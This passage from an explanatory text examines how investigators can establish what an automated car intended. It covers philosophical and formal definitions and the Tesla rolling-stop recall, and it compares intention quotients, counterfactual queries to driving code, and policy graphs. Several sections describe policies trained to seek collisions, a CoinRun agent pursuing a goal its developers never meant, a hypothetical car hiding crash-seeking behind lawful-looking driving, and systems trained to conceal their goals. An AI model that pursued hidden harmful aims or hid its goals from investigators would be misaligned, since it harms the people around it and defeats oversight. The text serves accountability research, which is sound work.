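A ranking of plans determines which trajectory the car should follow, but the same trajectory can rank first for different reasons. In the zebra-crossing example, the car might stop short of the line because of the pedestrian or because of the queue on the far side. Someone who asks whether it intended to give way wants to know which. The question is hard to answer, partly because people use "intention" for at least five things when they talk about driving systems. Suppose both the pedestrian and the queue are there and the car stops:

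| Sense | What it refers to | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Selected plan | What the planner has chosen but the car has not yet carried out | Stop 4 m short of the line |
| Functional intention | The outcome that the policy steers towards, judged by what it does and would do | Avoid getting stuck on the crossing |
| Design intent | What the developers meant the system to do | Give way to pedestrians |
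| Stated reason | Text in which a driving model explains its action | "Slowing for a pedestrian" |
| Signalled intention | What the vehicle communicates to others about its future actions | A message to nearby cars that it will slow down |

All the entries in the right-hand column could be true of the same car on a single approach. Its developers could have wanted it to give way, and its explanation could mention the pedestrian, even though it would have driven on if the road beyond had been clear. Predicting the intentions of other road users, such as whether a pedestrian means to cross, is a separate subject.

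### Plans, signals and stated reasons

Philosophers also use "intention" in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Bratman (1987) concentrates on intentions for the future and treats them as elements of partial plans. In an earlier paper, *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman rejected the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs, because people plan and often settle in advance what they will do. According to Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, an intention for the future stores the result of a decision, commits the person to it and gives them a fixed point around which to make other plans.

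Computer scientists built this idea into software. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe systems with beliefs (information about the likely state of the world), desires (objectives and their priorities) and intentions (the currently chosen course of action). One such system, for managing air traffic, was on trial at Sydney airport. Rao and Georgeff include intentions because a system that reconsiders its choice at every step may use up the time it needs for acting, while one that always finishes what it began may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Designers therefore have to decide what can make the system drop a plan:

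| Type of agent | What can make it drop a plan | A car that has decided to drive past a pedestrian at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed | No new belief or desire that conflicts with the plan | Keeps going after the pedestrian steps out |
| Single-minded | New beliefs | Brakes when it detects the pedestrian stepping out |
| Open-minded | New beliefs or new desires | Also changes its plan if the passenger picks another destination |

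The trajectory a planner has just selected is an intention under Rao and Georgeff's definition. It is a weak one by Bratman's standard, because a car that replans ten times a second is committed to each trajectory for only a tenth of a second. Bridewell warns that the terms used in these systems mean much less than they do in everyday use. An evaluator who can read the selected plan can still check it against a rule, whatever it is called, but the plan doesn't show why the planner selected it.

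A car can reveal part of its plan by signalling. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) uses the definition in an SAE standard, where intent is information about the sender's future actions that helps the receiver decide what to do. In the paper's simulated motorway merge, a car on the motorway commits to a limited set of actions, such as keeping its speed or slowing down, and sends that set to a car on the ramp. If it then speeds up, it has broken its commitment, and an evaluator can tell this without knowing the car's goal. The motorway car keeps to its commitment even in runs where it sends no message, so a car can have a plan without signalling it.

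Stated reasons are easy to confuse with aims. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts which human reasons should guide an automated car's manoeuvres. They sought reasons that justify an action, which they distinguish from reasons that motivate it. "The pedestrian has priority" justifies stopping at the crossing even if the car stopped only because of a queue.

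### A rolling stop by design

Sometimes the developers' own intent breaks a constraint. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to a limited group of drivers who were trying out its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. NHTSA (2022) lists this software under driver assistance, so it was not an ADS, but it did decide how to handle a stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's account, explains that the car could pass through an all-way stop (a junction with a stop sign on every approach) at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph if it met seven conditions:

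1. The function was on in the driver's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The stop rule formalised earlier has a threshold of 0.1 m/s, so a car that never went slower than the top speed of 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) would have a robustness of −2.4 m/s.

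Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles, and it disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but it wrote in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided the cars had a safety defect.

A rolling stop that followed the seven conditions matched the design intent, so those cars had not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. An evaluator who compared their behaviour with Tesla's design intent would have passed every one of them. Design intent is therefore a poor substitute for the constraint, but it is very useful evidence. Anyone who knew the conditions could predict, without waiting for a crash or counting violations, that every car with the function switched on would roll through every junction that met those conditions.

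The conditions also refer to the pedestrians that the car *detected*, and it may have missed some. Koopman and Widen point out that a company whose car ignored the duty to stop and then hit an undetected pedestrian could be liable for negligent driving.

Few cases have such clear documentation. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same software, and Fortune (2023) reports that failing to stop completely was again among the problems. A rolling stop looks the same on a recording whether developers programmed it, the software learned it from human drivers, or the car detected the sign too late.

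### Intended effects and foreseen effects

If no document establishes what a driving policy was aiming for, an evaluator has to work it out, which requires a way to distinguish aims from side effects. For example, a car that brakes for a pedestrian also delays the driver behind, but that delay is presumably a side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea: an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. To make this exact, they need the agent's beliefs, as probabilities, and its utilities, which are numbers for how good each result is. Suppose the agent takes action $a$. It intends to affect a set of outcomes $O$, or outcomes belonging to that set, if

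$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\big] \;\le\; \max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a';\, O \leftarrow O_a)\big]$$

and no smaller set will do. Here $a'$ ranges over the alternatives chosen for comparison, and $O \leftarrow O_a$ means holding the outcomes in $O$ at the values they would have had under $a$. In words, once the agent has those outcomes anyway, some other action is at least as good.

Suppose a policy assigns 10 to the pedestrian getting across safely, −2 to the delay from braking and nothing to the driver behind. The only alternative is to hold speed:

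| Outcome held fixed | Value of braking | Value of holding speed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | – |
| The pedestrian gets across safely | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| The driver behind loses time | 8 | 0 | No |

The definition has to cover sets of outcomes because an agent can have more than one reason for an action. Suppose the policy also assigns 10 to keeping the crossing clear of the queue, so that braking is worth 18. If the pedestrian were safe in any case, holding speed would be worth only 10, and the car would still brake to keep the crossing clear. If the crossing were clear in any case, the car would still brake to protect the pedestrian. Testing each outcome separately would therefore imply, oddly, that the car intended neither. If both outcomes were guaranteed, holding speed would be worth 20, which is more than the 18 for braking, so the car intended both.

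*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. The destruction of the car is an unintended side effect, since Bob would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

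Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, under which the particular outcome an agent intends must be the best one possible. A video recommender whose goal is long viewing times does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, it would intend only that outcome, although it has no way to make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent can bring about according to its own model of the world.

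The agent's model matters in another of their examples. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. By the same reasoning, a car that failed to detect a pedestrian cannot have intended to hit them, however serious the collision.

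*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that the law treats a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely to accompany the result the person wanted. This is called oblique intent. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a side effect qualifies if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, calculated either over all the action's possible outcomes or only over those in which the agent gets what it wanted.

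This matters for driving because a competent car will seldom aim to violate a constraint. The planner in the earlier example squeezed past the cyclist to save 20 seconds. But its own violation score showed 0.8 metres less clearance than required, so passing too close was practically certain. With a threshold of 95%, the close pass was obliquely intended, but a collision, which the planner had given a 1% chance, was not. The test does not use the agent's utilities, so an evaluator could apply it to a planner's recorded forecasts without working out what the planner was trying to achieve.

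### What a driving record leaves open

For direct intention, the utilities are essential, and nobody can look them up in most learned systems. The obvious alternative is to infer the aim from how the car drives. The argument that a record of driving cannot settle the aim runs like this:

1. A driving record contains a finite number of situations and what the car did in each.
2. Different aims can lead to the same actions in all of those situations and to different actions elsewhere.
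3. If developers write a goal into software in a form that governs what the car does, an inspector can read it there.
4. A learned policy contains no such statement of its goal.
5. So for a learned policy, the record on its own does not determine the aim.

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) support the steps about software. They write that an investigator can read intentions directly from the code of the kind of agent Rao and Georgeff describe, but that intentions are not explicitly present in agents produced by machine learning.

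Suppose a car has approached a zebra crossing 100 times. On 40 approaches a pedestrian was waiting and traffic was queueing on the far side, and the car slowed down. On the other 60 there was neither, and it held its speed. Several aims fit this record perfectly:

| Possible aim | Pedestrian and queue (40 times) | Neither (60 times) | Pedestrian only (never) | Queue only (never) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
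| Give way to pedestrians | Slows | Holds speed | Slows | Holds speed |
| Avoid stopping on the crossing | Slows | Holds speed | Holds speed | Slows |
| Both | Slows | Holds speed | Slows | Slows |
| Drive as the people in the training data did | Slows | Holds speed | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |

Recording approaches with a pedestrian and no queue would help identify the car's aim, because a car that slowed on those would be doing more than avoiding the queue. Another thousand approaches of the two kinds already recorded would not help. Even a car that slowed with no queue present might be slowing only for pedestrians who are looking at it, or only in daylight. If ten yes-or-no features of the scene could matter, they have 1,024 combinations, and two aims could lead to different behaviour in any combination missing from the record.

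This has happened with real learned policies, though in a computer game. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to play CoinRun, in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end looked the same as going for the coin. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, although its developers had meant it to collect coins. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did go after it.

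In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) imagine an automated car at a junction where another car, which has right of way, is signalling a right turn. The automated car pulls out, the other car goes straight on and they collide. The automated car is at fault whatever it intended, but its behaviour fits three accounts of its intention. It may have relied on the turn signal, as many people would. It may have been recklessly impatient. Or it may have been looking for chances to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud, while avoiding blatant violations of traffic law. Judson and colleagues add that a car that relied on the signal and a car that wanted to crash could give exactly the same explanation for pulling out: it would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

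A driving record gives the least evidence of a system's aim when the car had little control over the result. Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated a collision with a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. Averaged over the approach, the chance of hitting the pedestrian differed by only 18 percentage points between the best and worst ways of driving they considered. Three quite different driving policies were almost indistinguishable on that recording.

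The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than it may appear. Human behaviour also fits more than one aim, yet people can still judge each other's purposes, partly by ignoring far-fetched possibilities. If an evaluator knows that a policy learned from drivers who gave way both with and without a queue, they have some reason to favour "give way to pedestrians" as its aim. The claim that learned systems hold no readable goal is also too strong for designs that combine learned sub-scores with a fixed formula, because the formula shows part of what they reward. However, a goal written in code is informative only if it has a real effect on the driving, and a scoring term for pedestrians has little effect if its weight is close to zero.

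The argument also leaves room for experiments on the policy itself. Ward and colleagues offer a second definition of intention, which depends only on how an agent changes its behaviour when someone fixes an outcome in advance. They prove that it agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent would choose the best policy after every such intervention, and would depart from an alternative only for a strictly better result. No real car meets those conditions exactly, so its behaviour after such interventions is strong evidence of its aim but not proof. There may also be no single aim to find, for example if the policy has learned the mixed habits of thousands of drivers.

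### Whether a safety constraint should mention intention

Although aims are hard to establish, the main reason to include them in safety constraints is liability. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". They note that where the law penalises an unintended harm, it almost always punishes the intended version too, and usually more severely. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies this to manufacturers. Nobody can formally verify most of this software before use, so some of it will cause harm. It is reasonable to hold a company whose agents harm people intentionally to a higher standard than one whose agents do so negligently or by accident. Another reason to include aims is that a car that looks for chances to crash might satisfy most rules of conduct for a long time.

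Knowing a car's aims also helps to predict what it will do in untested situations. A car that gives way and a car that avoids queues have equally clean records over the 100 approaches, but only the first is safe for a pedestrian when the road beyond is clear. Bridewell describes how Lee Sedol, playing Go against the program AlphaGo, could not predict its moves from how the software worked, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the design stance, which people take towards a toaster when they predict its behaviour from what it was built to do.

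A victim's injuries are the same whatever the car intended. "Do not intentionally hit pedestrians" would be a much weaker constraint than "do not hit pedestrians", and it would give manufacturers a defence that is hard to disprove, because the driving record will usually be consistent with some innocent intention. These objections seem decisive against adding intention to ordinary rules of conduct.

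A different objection is that machines have no intentions. Bridewell cites experiments in which people expected an intentional action to involve skill and awareness. If someone hits the bullseye with their first ever dart, people tend to credit luck, even though the thrower wanted to hit it. A car may be very skilled at braking, but it is unclear whether it is aware of anything. Ward and colleagues cite a warning that words such as "believes" and "intends" encourage people to think of AI systems as human. Judson and colleagues themselves describe today's decision algorithms as "fancy toasters" that act on behalf of whoever controls them.

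Their reply is functionalist. It defines intention by its role in producing behaviour, not by what intention is made of or feels like. A court can't observe a human defendant's thoughts either, so it finds that someone caused harm on purpose if the facts show that they acted as a person with that purpose would. An investigator can reach the same kind of finding about an algorithm without assuming that the car has an inner life, then use it to judge the company that put the algorithm on the road.

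The reply works well for prediction, which depends only on what the car would do, but it is less complete for liability. Judson and colleagues leave open how to treat an apparent aim that comes from a software fault and contradicts what the developers demonstrably wanted. Tesla's rolling stops do not raise this difficulty, because the company had chosen them. If a learned system picked up rolling stops from human drivers against its developers' wishes, the policy would have an aim that nobody at the company shared. The company would not have intended the violations, though it might well have been negligent in not finding them.

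"Stop at stop signs" should therefore apply to rolling stops whether they are designed, learned or accidental, and intention can be considered later, when an authority sets a penalty or assesses what else the car is likely to do. But a few constraints, such as the German ethics commission's ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims, depend on the reasons for a choice. If a car in an unavoidable crash steers towards an older person and away from a younger one, it may have done so because of their ages or because that path left more room to brake, and its trajectory would be the same in either case. A regulator can still write the ban without the word "intention", by requiring that the choice stay the same when only the person's age changes. Checking that requirement means finding out what the car would have done if the person had been a different age.

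## Inferring intention from what the system would have done

Counterfactual questions, about what a car would have done in a different situation, can reveal whether it chooses victims by age and help establish whether it meant to hit a pedestrian. Researchers have developed two methods for answering these questions, one using probabilities and the other logic. When only recordings are available, a statistical method can still suggest what a vehicle was trying to do, but the evidence is weaker.

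### The best and worst the car could have done

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from an event, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and compare the car's policy with the policies that would make the event most and least likely. They describe the situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the car's action. A state might contain the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed and the condition of the road. The probabilities account for everything the car does not control, including the pedestrian's decisions.

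Software called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely a policy is to bring about the event from any state. It can also find the highest and lowest probabilities that any allowed policy could achieve. The gap between them is the scope of agency:

$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)$$

The intention quotient says where the car's own policy $\pi$ falls within that gap:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

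A quotient of 1 means that no allowed policy would make the event more likely, and 0 means that none would make it less likely.

Suppose the event is a collision at a crossing, and the model checker gives these probabilities at two moments of the approach:

| Distance to the crossing | Lowest | Car's policy | Highest | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
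| 3 m | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

At 3 metres the car does almost the worst thing it could, but by then a collision is likely whatever it does. A slightly late reaction could explain the high quotient, so it is too little to conclude anything from. At 20 metres the car has far more influence, and its policy is much closer to the safest than to the most dangerous. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each quotient by its scope when they combine states:

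$$\rho_\pi = \frac{0.85 \times 0.29 + 0.15 \times 0.87}{0.85 + 0.15} \approx 0.38$$

An unweighted average would be 0.58.

With perfect knowledge of the world, a car that intended the event would have a quotient of exactly 1 in every state. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, gives three reasons why a real car that intended the event might score lower: its training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or its developers may have trained it in a model of the world that differs from the investigator's. The investigator therefore sets thresholds. In the published case study, if the average scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of unintentional behaviour. Any other result is inconclusive. The two moments in the table have an average scope of exactly 0.5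 and a combined quotient of 0.38, so they are inconclusive.

The calculation also works for avoiding an event. The scope stays the same and the quotient becomes $1 - \rho$, so an investigator can ask whether a car was trying to give way. At the zebra crossing with both a pedestrian and a queue, let the event be that the car drives over the crossing before the pedestrian. If the comparison allows only policies that never stop on a crossing, none of them can go while the queue is there. The highest and lowest probabilities of the event are then both zero, so the scope is zero too. Once the investigator removes the queue from the model, the car can either go or give way, and its policy shows which it does.

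### Three driving policies and one collision

The case study is the simulated collision in which three different policies looked almost the same. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. The car travels at up to 5 m/s and can brake, accelerate or coast. The pedestrian moves a metre at a time and prefers to use the crossing and stay out of the car's way. The model has about 120,000 states.

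For the recorded approach, the policy under investigation has a quotient of 0.73 but an average scope of only 0.18. The next step is to look at counterfactual scenarios, which resemble the recorded one but differ in some respect. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest three ways to generate them. An expert can ask, for example, what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible sooner. Software can vary a few facts that somebody has identified as relevant. Software can also search for states that are close to the recorded ones by a mathematical measure of distance. This search needs the least human judgement, but it takes a lot of computation and is hard to explain.

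They chose to vary a few facts. Each scenario keeps the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian and changes where the slippery stretch begins and ends, how slippery it is, how careful the pedestrian is around cars, and whether the truck is there. The software adds five scenarios at a time until the evidence meets the thresholds or it reaches a limit:

| Scenarios, including the recorded one | Quotient | Scope |
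|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The extra scenarios barely changed the quotient, but they mattered because they included dry roads and clear views. In those conditions, a carefully driven car could easily have avoided the pedestrian, yet this policy still performed almost as badly as possible. Computing the 21 scenarios took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

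The policy really was trying to hit the pedestrian. *Towards Responsible AI* explains that its author had programmed it to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose. The other two policies were a reckless driver that ignores the pedestrian's position and a cautious driver:

| Policy | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-seeking | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
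| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of unintentional behaviour |

These results match the way the policies were designed, which is encouraging, but the person who built the test also knew the answers. The thesis describes its thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices", and different choices would have changed the results. At a threshold of 0.9, the test would have been inconclusive for the car programmed to hit pedestrians, and at 0.5 the reckless car would have counted as intending to hit them. The thesis suggests stricter thresholds for criminal cases than for civil ones. That is sensible, but a quotient of 0.86 does not mean there is an 86% chance that the car intended the collision, so a court could not convert a standard of proof directly into a threshold.

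As printed, the definition of a collision covers every state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, which would include a pedestrian on the road 40 metres ahead. The intended word was presumably "and", but even then, a car that passed 4 metres from the pedestrian would count as having hit them.

In the thesis, a middling quotient counts as a sign of negligence or recklessness. A driver who wants to cause harm would wait for the pedestrian to be vulnerable, whereas a reckless one behaves the same wherever the pedestrian is. But a middling average can also come from a car that avoids pedestrians by day and drives at them by night. With quotients of 0.10 by day and 0.96 by night, it would average 0.53 over equal numbers of day and night scenarios, the same as the reckless driver. An investigator should look at the scenarios individually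 before concluding that the behaviour was reckless.

### Putting questions to the program

Judson and colleagues' tool, soid, instead analyses the driving program itself. An investigator picks a critical moment from the car's logs, describes how the situation might have been different, and asks what the program would have decided. The tool returns a proof or a concrete example.

It does this in two stages. The first, symbolic execution, runs the program with unknowns in place of some of the recorded values and collects the conditions that lead to each possible outcome. Suppose a very simple program lets the car go if the other car is signalling right or is more than 12 metres away. It has these paths:

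| Other car's signal | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Any | Go |
| Anything else | More than 12 m | Go |
| Anything else | 12 m or less | Wait |

In the second stage, a program called a solver searches the conditions for an answer. Suppose the automated car went when the other car was 8 metres away and signalling right. The investigator asks whether the automated car *might* have waited if the signal had been different. The solver finds that it would have waited if the other car had been 8 metres away with no signal on. The investigator then asks whether the automated car *would* have waited at every distance from 5 to 15 metres if the other car had not been signalling right. The solver returns a counterexample, such as 13 metres, at which the automated car would still have gone.

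Let $\varphi$ describe the altered situations, $F$ the recorded one, $\Pi$ the program and $\beta$ the behaviour in question. The answer to a "might" question is yes if some set of values satisfies

$$\varphi \wedge \neg F \wedge \Pi \wedge \beta$$

and the answer to a "would" question is yes if every set of values satisfies

$$(\varphi \wedge \neg F \wedge \Pi) \Rightarrow \beta$$

The term $\neg F$ excludes what actually happened, so that the recorded decision cannot count as an answer to a question about alternatives. The ban on choosing victims by age becomes a "would" question: if the person's age alone had been different, would the car have steered the same way?

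Judson and colleagues try the tool on the collision in which an automated car pulls out in front of another car that is signalling a right turn but goes straight on. The automated car could have been reasonable, impatient or looking for a crash. Two questions separate these possibilities:

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have made it wait? | Yes | No | No |
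| If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes |

A reasonable car relied on the signal, so a different signal could have changed its decision. The second question is whether the car lured the other car into a crash. A car that arrives first can go, but one that intends to crash may wait so that the other car drives out in front of it.

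To test this, the developers trained three versions of a car's decision model by trial and error in a driving simulator called Duckietown, each with different rewards. The reasonable version received a heavy penalty for crashing. The impatient version received 2,000 points for finishing a journey and lost nothing for a collision. The crash-seeking version received 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. The tool had access to the program and its logs but not to the simulator.

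The timed tests asked a looser version of the bait question, which varied the other car's position as well as its signal:

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 s |
| Might it have waited with another signal? | Yes | No | No | 8 s |
| The same, with a third car waiting outside the junction | Yes | No | No | 16–17 s |
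| Might it have waited if the other car's signal and position had been different? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 s |

The questions about signal and position are enough to tell the three cars apart. The third car made no difference to the decision and added no paths through the program, though it doubled the time. Allowing a continuous range of positions raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and multiplied the time by roughly 18 to 36. That is a small range for one car at one junction, and a real investigation would involve many such quantities.

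Such questions can also help divide responsibility. Judson and colleagues imagine a crash in which a turning truck hides a pedestrian from an automated car. Equipment at the junction detects the pedestrian but wrongly warns the car of a cyclist. The car's own sensors recognise the pedestrian too late. If the warning made the car brake, and a correct warning would have made it brake harder, much of the blame belongs to the equipment. If the car would not have responded to either warning, the equipment's mistake made little difference.

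*soid*, a later paper by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, presents a web interface for lawyers and regulators. The investigator moves a slider to the critical moment, changes the other cars through menus and asks whether the car might or would have stopped. The interface makes the tool easier to use, but the investigator still has to think of the right question.

### Working only from recordings

Both methods need access to the car's policy or code, which a regulator or a victim's lawyer may not have. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses only observations of what an agent did and what was around it.

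The method first reduces each moment to a short description, such as "medium speed, crossing ahead, pedestrian ahead". These descriptions become the points of a graph, and the connections between them record which actions the vehicle took and how often each led to another description. The investigator then lists possible desires, each defined as a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil it there. For example, a vehicle fulfils the desire to let a pedestrian cross if it brakes or stops when approaching a crossing with a pedestrian ahead.

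The intention value of a desire in a given situation is the total probability of all paths from there that fulfil the desire. Suppose the desire is to give way, and a vehicle approaching a crossing with a pedestrian ahead brakes 80% of the time and otherwise drives on. The intention value in that situation is 0.8. If a pedestrian appears in half of the vehicle's approaches to an empty crossing, the value at the empty crossing is 0.4. The investigator attributes an intention wherever the value reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore attribute an intention to give way once the pedestrian is there, but not before.

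This example shows a weakness in the measure. The value at the empty crossing is low mainly because pedestrians often fail to appear, which has nothing to do with whether the vehicle intends to stop for them. Unlike the intention quotient, which corrects for what the vehicle could have achieved, the intention value is closer to a forecast of what will happen.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings. They used 830 recordings of about 20 seconds each, or roughly four and a half hours of driving. They described each moment with eleven features, including speed, lane position and whether there was a stop sign ahead, and drew up lists of safe and unsafe desires. With a threshold of 0.5, the main results were:

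| Desire | Share of the time with an attributed intention | Chance of fulfilment once attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

A higher threshold would make fulfilment more likely but leave more of the driving without an explanation.

The stop-sign percentages cannot show how often the vehicle broke the law. In daytime recordings, the vehicle intended to ignore a stop sign 3.6% of the time and to slow or stop for one only 2.6% of the time. The desire to ignore a stop sign covers any moment when the vehicle is moving near one, with no relevant traffic light, and is neither braking nor stopping. A car pulling away after a full stop could meet that definition, and so could one that has not yet reached the point where it needs to brake. Both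 would satisfy the stop rule formalised earlier if they came to a standstill in the stop zone.

Gaps in the data caused other problems. The maps do not record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. At night the vehicle never intended either to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. The researchers suggest that the vehicle's vision or the labels may have been at fault, or that the night recordings came from areas without stop signs. In one recording, part of a lane divider was missing from the map, so the graph did not indicate any intention to change lanes until well after the lane change had begun.

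The graph's explanations depend heavily on the list of desires, as the same recording shows. Another car cut in without signalling, and the vehicle braked. The graph's explanation was that braking very slightly furthered a lane change to the left. The obvious reason, avoiding a collision, was not on the list. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend looking for situations with no clear intention and adding new desires to explain them, which would probably have fixed this case. This approach would not help when a wrong desire from the list fits well. For example, if a vehicle slowed only for queues, but a pedestrian was present every time and the descriptions did not mention queues, the graph would assign high confidence to an intention to give way.

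It is also unclear whose intentions the graph captured. Montese and colleagues describe the recording vehicle as automated but mention "the driver" when discussing why it failed to slow for pedestrians. If a person was driving some or all of the time, the method would have worked the same way, but the results would reflect that person's intentions, at least in part.

A policy graph is most useful for picking out, from thousands of recordings that nobody has time to watch, the approaches to stop signs that deserve a closer check. It provides weaker evidence of intention than the other two methods, because it summarises what the vehicle did in the situations it met and cannot be used to test what the vehicle would have done in others.

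### Who may be compared with the car

The intention quotient is sensitive to which policies the investigator allows in the comparison. In the case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out policies that stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres, because comparing a normal car with one that hardly moves would be unfair. That is reasonable, but an interested party could push such exclusions further. Take the state 20 metres from the crossing, where the car's own policy has a 0.30 chance of a collision:

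| Policies allowed | Lowest | Highest | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the original comparison | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| All except the most cautious | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| All except the most dangerous | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

In the original comparison, this state alone leaves the car's intention undecided. If the manufacturer persuaded the investigator to exclude very cautious driving as unrealistic, the same state would become evidence that the car was not trying to hit anyone. Excluding the most dangerous driving instead would make the car look as if it was trying to, although the scope would then be too small for a finding. The investigator should settle the comparison before calculating any quotients, and preferably before knowing which car is involved.

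The requirement for enough scope prevents some mistakes, but it also makes intention hard to establish. Over a single recording, the combined quotient multiplied by the average scope equals the average amount by which the car's policy raises the chance of the event above the lowest possible. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5, that amount must be at least 37.5 percentage points for a finding of intention. A car that sought collisions but could seldom cause one would not be found to intend them unless the investigator devised scenarios that gave it better opportunities.

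A more basic objection is that the quotient cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. If the event is "the driver behind loses time", a car that stops early for a pedestrian and waits a long while may have a quotient close to 1, even though it does not aim to delay that driver. Scenarios with a drier road or a better view would not reveal the mistake, because the pedestrian is still in all of them. The investigator has to remove the pedestrian from the scenario and see whether the car still holds up the driver behind. For the collision case study, an equivalent test would be to add a route that was just as quick but did not endanger the pedestrian. The crash-seeking car should reject that route at least some of the time, whereas a car that aimed only to arrive quickly would have no reason to.

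### Models, code and scale

A quotient's accuracy depends on the model of the world used to calculate it. After a real crash on a wet road, the parties would probably dispute how slippery the road was and how likely the pedestrian was to step back, and the probabilities depend on both. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that adequate models often do not exist, though they expect better simulators to help.

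Judson and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only what the program would decide next, while the surroundings stay as the investigator has set them. They therefore need no model of how the other driver would react. Without such a model, however, the tool cannot show whether waiting would have prevented the crash. It could also miss an aim that the car pursues through a series of decisions that each look harmless alone.

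Getting the information these methods need is harder. To calculate a quotient, the investigator needs to know which action the policy takes in every relevant state. If the policy is stored in a neural network, the investigator would first have to translate it into that form. The investigator could try to reconstruct the policy from recordings, but *Towards Responsible AI* warns that such reconstructions are vulnerable to systems trained to hide their goals. The soid tool needs the program and authentic logs. It assumes that the program always makes the same decision in the same situation, and as published it does not support deep neural networks. It therefore can't be used on most of the end-to-end driving systems whose aims are hardest to determine by other means.

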